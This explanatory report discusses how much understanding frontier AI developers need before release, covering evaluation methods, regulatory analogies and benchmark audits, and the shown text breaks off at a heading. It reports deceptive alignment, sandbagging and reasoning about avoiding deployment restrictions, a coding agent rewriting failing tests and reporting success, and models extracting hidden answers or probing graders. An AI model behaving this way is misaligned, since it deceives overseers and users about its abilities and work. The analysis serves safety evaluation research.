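# How well an AI system must be understood before it is released in a competitive market

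## What it means to understand an AI system before release

Understanding an AI system before release means knowing enough about what it will do, and why, to decide whether people outside the company that built it should be able to use it. This matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build, test and release these models in competition with one another. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

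### Why the makers do not already know

Programmers of ordinary software write explicit instructions for what the program does. The developers of a frontier model write a training procedure instead. They choose the structure of a neural network, a numerical objective (such as predicting the next word of a text) and a rule for adjusting the network when it makes a mistake, then run the procedure on a very large collection of examples. The adjustments change the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. A finished model has billions or trillions of weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the difficulty is that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

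Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same imbalance in much smaller networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Anyone with the trained network can inspect every weight, yet nobody could say, except by pointing at the weights, how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to store the game's complexity. A system that handles many such domains should be harder still to summarise. This is a conjecture, and researchers have since extracted some readable structure from large models. Barez and colleagues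 nonetheless find that methods for explaining models have fallen behind what the models can do.

Several companies write a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how their model should behave, but training makes the model follow it only in part. The objective that the algorithm optimises captures only some of what the developers want, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the safety training that developers add later may not carry over to every input. A user can sometimes get past the safety training by writing in a language that is rare in the training data.

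### Four senses of understanding

When people say that nobody understands an AI system, they may have any of four kinds of understanding in mind. The first is being able to predict what the system will do, or how often, in the conditions that matter for the release decision. The second is being able to explain what mechanism produces a behaviour, either inside the trained network or in the training that shaped it. The third is knowing the inputs, tools and users for which the predictions stop holding. The fourth is being able to change one behaviour on purpose without changing the others.

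A minor episode at OpenAI shows that a developer can have any of these without the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that began with its model GPT-5.1, which put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained about the model's manner, staff found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI had measured the increase but had no explanation for it, and the level did not look alarming.

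Some months later, with GPT-5.4, a second analysis found where the habit was concentrated. ChatGPT at that time let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore mentioned nearly 80 times as often per response with the Nerdy setting as without it. Someone with those two figures could predict fairly well which responses would mention goblins without knowing why they did.

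OpenAI found the explanation in its training records. It had trained the Nerdy personality by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring signal rewards some outputs above others. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that staff examined, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin over answers to the same problem that did not. This accounted for the habit under the Nerdy setting, but goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen it. OpenAI therefore compared training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in both. Because the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, an engineer reasoning from its design would have greatly underestimated how far the habit had spread. The comparison revealed the spread without requiring a theory of the cause.

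GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, so the explanation came too late to keep the habit out of that model. When employees noticed mentions of goblins again while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction to suppress them. Writing such an instruction requires no knowledge of reward signals, but the instruction leaves the learned tendency in place, and OpenAI published a command that users can run to remove it and allow the creatures again. Removing the tendency at its source did require the explanation. OpenAI withdrew the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data.

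This case is OpenAI's own account of a harmless quirk, its model's mentions of goblins, which a word search can find. A habit of hiding failed work from a user would be far harder to count. OpenAI also identified only the reward responsible for the quirk and did not describe the computation inside the network that produces it.

### Elgin's definition

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding. On her definition, a person who understands a topic is committed to a broad, connected account of it. The account must be based on facts, and the person must be willing to revise it when reasons or evidence count against it. The account must also enable the person to draw nontrivial conclusions, argue for them and, in some cases, act on them.

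Understanding, as Elgin defines it, is something like a skill. Colombo, in his review of Elgin's *True Enough* (2017), describes it as knowing which inferences to draw from an account and which to avoid, and which actions to take and which not to. Accurate test scores do not meet this definition if nobody can connect them with one another or infer anything from them about an untested case. A full printout of the weights fails for the same reason. All four senses can contribute to the skill, but none of them alone guarantees it.

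The definition also does not require a complete account, or even a strictly true one. Scientists routinely understand the world through models they know to be inaccurate, provided that the models stay connected to the facts. Elgin's standard is that an account be true enough, and a review of *True Enough* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* stresses that this depends on the purpose at hand. For example, a company might assume that its coding agent has a fixed error rate, although it knows that the rate varies from task to task. That simplification is harmless when deciding how many support staff to hire, but dangerous when deciding whether the agent may change a bank's payment software, because the average can hide the few kinds of task on which the agent fails badly. The company therefore has to specify the decision before it can judge whether it understands the agent well enough.

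### The basic vocabulary

A system's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get its best performance, and its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, an agent with access to a customer's database may well be able to delete the database but almost never do so.

Behavioural evaluations judge a system only by its outputs and actions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of what a person can accomplish with the model's help, and warns that both measure stand-ins for the real risk. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a biological attack can check its answers about laboratory methods or time how long volunteers take to draw up a plan, but neither test includes an actual attack.

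Interpretability is a set of methods for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Having a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues doubt that it still is, now that companies work under greater time pressure and can have AI systems draft the text.

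### The stages at which the question arises

A developer has to ask at several stages whether it understands a system well enough. The first is internal deployment, when the company may use the system itself, sometimes without ever releasing it. Release means making the system available outside the company, whether to selected customers, to the public or as downloadable weights. A mistake is harder to undo at each later stage.

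| Stage | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It can stop the run, return to an earlier saved version or discard the model | The time and computing power it has spent; the model's outputs may already have entered the training data of a successor |
| Internal deployment | It can withdraw the system from its own staff | Code and decisions that the system has already contributed inside the company |
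| Limited release | It can cut off or restrict a known group of customers | Actions that the system has taken on their behalf |
| Public release on the developer's own servers | It can update the system for everyone, tighten safeguards or switch the service off | Harm in the meantime, and disruption for customers whose products depend on the system |
| Open weights | It can ask hosting sites to remove their copies | Every copy that someone has already downloaded, including versions without safeguards |

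Publishing the weights is the only one of these steps that is strictly irreversible. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot force them to accept a correction. Bengio and colleagues also point out that open weights can help people understand the model, because many more researchers can examine it and find its flaws. But they can do so only after the weights are published, which is too late for their findings to affect the decision to publish. Releasing a model to progressively larger groups provides some of that benefit while the developer can still reverse the release.

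Theft could remove the difference between the stages. A thief who copied an unreleased model's weights would have the same access to them that an open release gives everyone, and less reason than the developer to keep the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

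### One release, three decisions

Suppose a company has finished a coding agent, a frontier model with tools that let it read a customer's code, run programs and submit changes with little supervision. The company expects customers to give the agent one million tasks a day, and it expects a rival to release a similar agent in four weeks. If the company releases its agent now and the agent does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, that will happen ten times a day, or about 280 times before the rival's release.

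One possible fault is that the agent, when it cannot repair a program, rewrites the test that the program fails and reports success. The company's engineers may be able to predict how many of the million daily tasks will end this way, and they may know which part of the training encouraged it. Whether it also happens in programming languages they never tested is a question about limits. They may or may not have a way to stop it that still lets the agent edit tests when a customer wants it to.

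The developer's executive has to choose between releasing the agent now, offering it to a few customers first, and waiting. She can see more of the evidence than anyone outside the company, and she knows what each week of delay will cost. She cannot redo every test herself. Barrett and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing direct grasp from warranted deference. She has direct grasp of the parts of the argument that she could reconstruct and defend herself. For other parts she may defer to her engineers, as long as she knows what role those parts play and can give good grounds for trusting the engineers. The paper also proposes a method for assessing a decision-maker's understanding.

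An outside evaluator has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims about its agent, and which of those claims to endorse. The evaluator has less information than the developer, who knows what data went into the training, which safety problems came up during development, and how the agent did in internal tests. Companies keep much of this private, partly to protect trade secrets. If the evaluator finds no problems, the agent may be sound, or the evaluator may have had too little access or time to find them.

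The regulator has to decide whether the company has met its legal duties, and whether to demand more information or intervene. She could look only at the agent's test scores or, under an understanding-based standard, also at how well the developer can explain what model it got and why. She will presumably have to ask the same of the rival. Bengio and colleagues call her position an evidence dilemma, because measures based on thin early evidence may not work, but the harm may come before she has firm evidence. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and the rival's release is four weeks away, so she has to work with the powers she already holds.

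## How much understanding a release decision needs

Some people think a company may release a system that nobody can explain if it has measured the results carefully enough. Others want the developer to show that it understands what it has trained. Regulators of aircraft and banks tend to require more when a mistake could do more harm.

### When good results are enough

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for judging AI by its results, using a choice between two surgeons. Woods (2022) paraphrases the argument in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, an article for the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre that Hinton advises. One surgeon is an AI system that cures 90 per cent of its patients but whose workings nobody can inspect. The other is a human who cures 80 per cent. If 1,000 patients all chose the human, about 100 more would remain uncured than if they all chose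 the AI.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments doctors don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

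London also notes that doctors have done harm by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who were not. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible account of why something should work. Choosing a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning may lead to more deaths.

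He adds a condition, which is that regulators should confine each system to the tasks for which it has been shown to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. His example is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. That was true of the hospital records, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had made them safer.

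London blames the proposed use and not the network, which had correctly predicted deaths under normal care. The researchers who reported the case instead preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. Both responses are reasonable, but London's works only if someone can say in advance which decisions the system will inform. The company with the coding agent cannot list what its customers will ask for in a million tasks a day.

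Hinton's patient has other advantages over the company. Somebody has already measured both cure rates, presumably on similar patients, and a failed operation harms only one person. The example also assumes that the machine operates the same way whether or not anyone is measuring its results.

### Hubinger's understanding-based standard

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, rejects that last assumption in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He accepts behavioural evaluations as a way to measure capability, but doubts that they can measure alignment, which is whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. A model with some other goal might behave well during tests in order to pass them. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned. An evaluator looking for this deception faces a capable opponent that is trying to avoid detection. Preventing the deception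 from arising in training does not necessarily involve such an opponent, so Hubinger thinks it may be easier.

Hubinger treats capability and alignment differently because of how training works. If evaluators suspect that a model is hiding its skill at some task, they can train it further on that task. A model that holds back scores badly, and the training adjusts it towards doing better. To keep hiding its skill, it would have to manipulate its own training, which Hubinger expects to be hard. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals already gives the answers that training rewards, so nothing pushes it to change, as a reader explained in a comment that Hubinger called basically right.

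Even a model with no hidden goal can look better than it is. If the company grades its coding agent by the share of programs that pass their tests, an agent that rewrites the failing tests will get a higher grade.

Hubinger also feared that governments and companies would settle too early on a weak evaluation, in which an outside auditor tests the finished model's behaviour but cannot inspect its internals or the versions saved during training. Once a pass came to mean that a model was safe, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of making sure it was not deceptive.

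Hubinger proposed instead to evaluate the developer's ability to understand what sort of model it got and why. The standard should be neutral as to method, so that a developer could rely on interpretability, an argument about how the training shaped the model, or a technique that nobody has invented yet. It should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, with more required as capability evaluations show the model to be more capable. Hubinger was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model that well. He would also keep behavioural testing, partly because it might turn up the first clear example of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

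The difficulty is how a developer would prove its understanding. Hubinger considered several existing techniques and found each of them insufficient.

In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour, replaces the activity in the remaining parts with activity recorded on other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If it does, her explanation includes enough of the network. But it may also include far too much, since a developer who claimed that the entire model matters for every behaviour would leave nothing to replace and would pass. A commenter reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was trying to fix this by penalising larger explanations and by letting an adversary bring back parts that the explanation had dismissed. Hubinger also objected that causal scrubbing is not neutral between methods, because it prescribes the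 form an explanation must take, and that it measures success over a chosen set of inputs, usually on average, whereas the dangerous behaviour may occur on rare inputs or on ones outside the set.

In an auditing game, investigators use their tools to find out how models differ, for example after another team has secretly altered some of them. A good result shows that the tools work on those models. Hubinger would count that in the tools' favour, but it does not show how well a company understands the model it wants to release.

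Prediction looks more promising, because whether a model will turn against its users is a question about its future behaviour. Hubinger objects that a developer can predict a model's behaviour well without understanding it, for example by training a similar model and watching what it does. It is also unclear whether success on cases that can be tested would carry over to those that cannot. He gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until it sees those factors, and testers cannot show it the factors in advance.

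He also suggested in the comments that if testers find a fault, the developer could try to fix it solely by removing examples from the training data. Success would be evidence that the developer knows what the model learned from which data, although retraining a frontier model for this purpose would cost too much. OpenAI's fix for the goblin habit would not count, because the company withdrew the reward signal as well as filtering the data.

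The proposal therefore has no pass mark. A regulator who adopted it as written would have to either accept evidence that Hubinger himself considers insufficient or reject every capable model. She would also have to allow for explanations that are wrong, as the London surgeons' was. Woods warns that people in machine learning readily accept an explanation that fits the pattern they have seen, even when it is incomplete or false. Hubinger's alternative to relying on behaviour alone depends on solving this problem, although his arguments against relying on behaviour alone do not.

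He expected the public to find the standard reasonable because, he wrote, using powerful systems without understanding them is very far from the norm in any other industry. The rules for medicines, aircraft and bank models only partly support this claim.

### What medicine, aviation and banking require

United States law requires a drug's maker to show through adequate and well-controlled investigations that the drug works. The maker doesn't have to know the mechanism, but if nobody knows it, the maker must state that on the label. The usual investigation is a randomised clinical trial, which assigns patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so that a difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Trials are needed because theory is a poor guide to whether a drug will work. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any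 use.

A drug trial covers a particular drug, condition and kind of patient. Doctors already have to use their judgement when a patient differs from the people in the trial, and the work customers give a coding agent will differ much more from its test cases. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. An approved drug stays the same, while a developer may replace its model within months. The closest equivalent to a trial for the coding agent would be a limited release in which the company compares the agent's work with that of programmers on the same tasks. Four weeks would be enough to find common faults, but probably not rare ones or those that take longer to appear.

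Aviation comes closer to what Hubinger wants. Engineers usually justify aircraft software by tracing its design back to written requirements, which does not work well for behaviour that a network has learned from data. In its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a supplement called learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform adequately on new data, and remain reliable when conditions vary. EASA also asks for explainability, the ability to give people clear and reliable information about how the system produces its results. Accident investigators need much more detail about the system's inner workings than pilots, who need information they can use in flight.

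EASA concedes that applicants may not always be able to understand how a system works internally, and may then have to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. The agency was more cautious about the most critical functions, and said it would at first accept no components trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment. It explained that the industry had little operating experience with such components and that some of the hardest objectives did not yet have an accepted means of compliance. The limit was lower still for components trained on unlabelled data. EASA intended to revisit these limits as experience grew. In June, EASA (2026) put out for comment a third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations with no human user present.

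*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), written for a conference of aviation authorities, states the principle behind these limits, which is that the effort spent on assurance should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output for safety without checking it, but may not if someone fully and independently verifies that output. The same distinction applies to coding agents, whose changes a programmer may or may not read before they take effect.

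But EASA's method starts from a declared operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. An applicant can describe the runways and weather in which a landing aid will operate and then collect data to cover them. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems. A frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, so assessors have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. The paper describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature.

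Banks have long relied on models that use data to estimate things such as the chance that a borrower will default. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies to replace guidance from 2011. A bank that follows it checks whether a model is conceptually sound, including its design, assumptions and choice of data, and compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The agencies consider it important to evaluate the theory behind some models, but accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. The amount of checking depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. The bank should also have experts who are independent enough to criticise the model and senior enough to get it changed.

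Banks generally do this before they first use a model. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company whose rival will release in four weeks would surely call its need urgent. For the coding agent, the exception would support a limited, closely monitored release, but hardly an unrestricted one.

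The guidance does not apply to such an agent. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider these models novel and rapidly changing, and they leave each bank to decide what controls the models need. The agencies plan to request information on them, according to the consultancy KPMG. The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The method would also be hard to transfer to agents, because a lender eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, but a customer may never find out that an agent rewrote a test.

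Hubinger's claim about other industries was therefore too broad, since none of the three requires knowing the mechanism in every case. But in all three, people who rely on results also limit what they use the product for and treat any wider use as a new question. Companies sell general-purpose models largely without that limit, so some of the confidence that a drug regulator gets from restricting use would have to come from understanding the system better or restricting its release.

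### Matching the requirement to the decision

How much understanding the company needs depends first on severity, the worst that the agent could plausibly do with the permissions it has. An agent that can only suggest changes is less dangerous than one that can install them on a hospital's servers. It also depends on whether the damage can be undone. A customer can restore yesterday's code, but can't make patient records private again after the agent has sent them to the wrong place. The number of users matters too, because rare faults occur more often with more users, and a single fault can affect many customers at once.

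Finally, the understanding needed depends on who can still intervene. In a 2025 review of the debate about explainability in medicine, Blackman found the case against autonomous black-box algorithms compelling, but not the case against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can overrule the system makes up for some of what she does not know about it, but only if she has time to think. If a programmer needed five minutes to check each of the agent's million daily tasks, the checking would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day. EASA also cautions that placing a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

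A company can estimate how much these factors change the requirement. Let *p* be the share of tasks that end in serious harm, *n* the number of tasks a day, and *t* the number of days before the company notices the problem and stops the agent. The expected number of serious harms by then is *p* × *n* × *t*. If the company will accept no more than one on average, *p* must not exceed 1 / (*n* × *t*).

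Suppose a limited release means 10,000 tasks a day and the company needs two days to notice and react. It can then tolerate serious harm in one task out of 20,000. At a million tasks a day, the figure falls to one in two million. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot stop the agent. Even if use stayed at a million tasks a day, the agent would perform 365 million tasks in the first year, and the total would keep rising.

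These figures assume that harms are separate, equally bad and spread at random. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who discovers how to trigger a fault can do so as often as they like, so an average rate measured beforehand is a poor guide to how often it will happen. This is why Hubinger wants guarantees about the worst case. When tests cannot show that serious harm is rare enough, the company can look for an explanation that gives grounds for believing it is, or it can reduce *n*, *t* or the agent's permissions until its evidence is enough. The calculation does not depend on the rival's release date, although that date makes waiting cost the company more.

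All of this assumes that the company knows roughly what its agent can do. If the company has overlooked the agent's ability to break into other companies' systems, it will underestimate the severity and then set too low a standard for all the other evidence. Hubinger's sliding scale and the capability thresholds in developers' own policies have the same weakness.

The table below applies the factors to the coding agent. It assumes that the limited release goes to 20 customers whose programmers review every change before it takes effect.

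| | Limited release | Public release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10,000 tasks a day | One million tasks a day, from anyone who signs up | Unknown, and the company cannot count it |
| Severity | Faulty code that gets past a reviewer | Damage to live systems, possibly at many customers at once | The same, plus whatever people can do with the agent after removing its safeguards |
| Reversibility | Customers can restore earlier code, and the company can end their access | The company can withdraw the agent, but customers' own users may already have suffered harm | The company cannot recall the copies |
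| Who can intervene | The customers' reviewers and the company | The company, and those customers who check the agent's work | Whoever runs the copy |
| Highest tolerable rate of serious harm | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 1 in 2 million tasks | 1 in 365 million tasks for the first year alone, if use stays at one million a day |
| Understanding needed | Measured failure rates on the kinds of work these customers do, and a clear view of what the agent could damage | In addition, knowledge of where those rates stop holding, an explanation of every serious failure found so far, and a tested way to correct the agent | In addition, good grounds for believing that the agent could not do severe harm even after a hostile user had retrained it |

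## Finding out what the system can do

A capability assessment tries to find the most a system can do in a dangerous field when a determined person uses it. The developer names a harm, chooses tasks that stand in for it, and tries to get the system's best performance on them. It then scores the results and compares them with a capability threshold, the level at which its own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Every step can introduce errors, so a careful developer acts somewhat before the system reaches the threshold.

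### From a harm to a set of tests

Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by the end of 2025, and nine of the policies set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The harms they list most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so harms they haven't identified will go untested.

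OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company derived tests for a coding model, released that February, from the harm the model might cause. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI could not test this by letting the model attack a real target, so it studied past attacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering serious weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

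OpenAI then tested discovery with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a prepared machine to retrieve a hidden string. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real weaknesses in web applications, and whole attacks with 15 scenarios it built on an imitation computer network.

All three tests are easier or narrower than a real attack. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the imitation network has less clutter than a real one and no defenders to interrupt an intruder. OpenAI therefore treats success on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient. The company learns more from a model's failure on tests like these than from its success. A model that cannot break into a practice network probably cannot break into a defended one, but the company has to know that the model was unable to break in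 and didn't just fail to during the test.

### Why a low score may mean little

Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's full capability in a test, by prompting, tools or further training. The result also depends on how many attempts the system gets. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail a single attempt 90 per cent of the time, but its chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 81 per cent. An attacker can usually try again, so OpenAI counted a network scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI averaged over single attempts, because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to notice.

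Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, gave it web search, a high reasoning setting and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. When the model gave up or asked for hints, the testers made it continue. It succeeded in 86 per cent of runs on simulated network attacks, but solved none of a separate set of longer, multi-stage scenarios. Because the testers tried so hard to get it to succeed, its failure on those scenarios is real evidence of a limit, whereas failure in one attempt with a plain prompt would have shown very little.

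A refusal can also look like inability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or deflected 30 per cent of the questions, so it appeared weaker than other models. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on science questions and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A model that recognises a test could do this. Further training on the task may recover the hidden skill, as Hubinger argued, but the training takes time and requires access to the model's weights. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared committed to eliciting full capabilities.

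### Testing with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model without its safeguards to learn how much harm could follow if someone got past them, and test the finished product, which refuses dangerous requests, to learn how well the safeguards work. Neither test can replace the other. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should run both and publish both results, which most did not do at the time.

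The researchers illustrated the point with four models that are now old. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, each answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so they looked equally dangerous on knowledge alone. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the original questions had to be harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They also stress that this was a demonstration and not a formal safety assessment.

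The score without safeguards matters most if the company plans to publish the weights or fears that someone will steal them, since the safeguards would then offer little protection. If the company runs the system on its own servers, the score with safeguards also matters, but it depends on how hard the testers tried to get past them.

### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take such a person two hours, and usually on a larger share of shorter ones.

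In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates, depending on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it submitted partial work designed to reveal the tests that would grade it. When METR counted such attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work.

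METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite it was using would take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. METR had anticipated this problem. In January METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, and removed or changed some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. A month later, in a progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved too much of it for the scores to separate them.

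METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This reasoning was sensible, but it wouldn't have worked for a model far above the trend, which is the kind a regulator would most want to identify.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and gives further reasons for caution. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

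In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the effect of errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. A release decision depends on the horizon of one model, which is less certain than the trend.

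In November METR replaced the chart with one based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, such as designing evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the usual error is to overestimate what models can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, where a computer can mark the answer.

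He may well be right about ordinary work, but an attacker's task often resembles a benchmark, since it is obvious whether a break-in has succeeded. A developer who overestimates a model may pay for unnecessary safeguards, while one who underestimates it may release it without the safeguards it needs.

### The SWE-bench audits

Code should be the easiest work to score, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects, in which a model receives a description of a bug and has to repair the program without seeing the tests. The benchmark was for a time the standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI used it to track progress under the Preparedness Framework.

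OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark in February. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that solved all the other problems in the 500-problem benchmark would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

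The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or answers during training. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's model could do this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent must have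 passed some of the broken ones. Two likely explanations are tests that accept incomplete repairs and cheating. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Tests understate a model's ability when they are too strict and overstate it when their contents have leaked, and these errors may not cancel out. To correct them, skilled people must spend time writing new tasks, keeping them private and reading what the model did.

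### A trial with people

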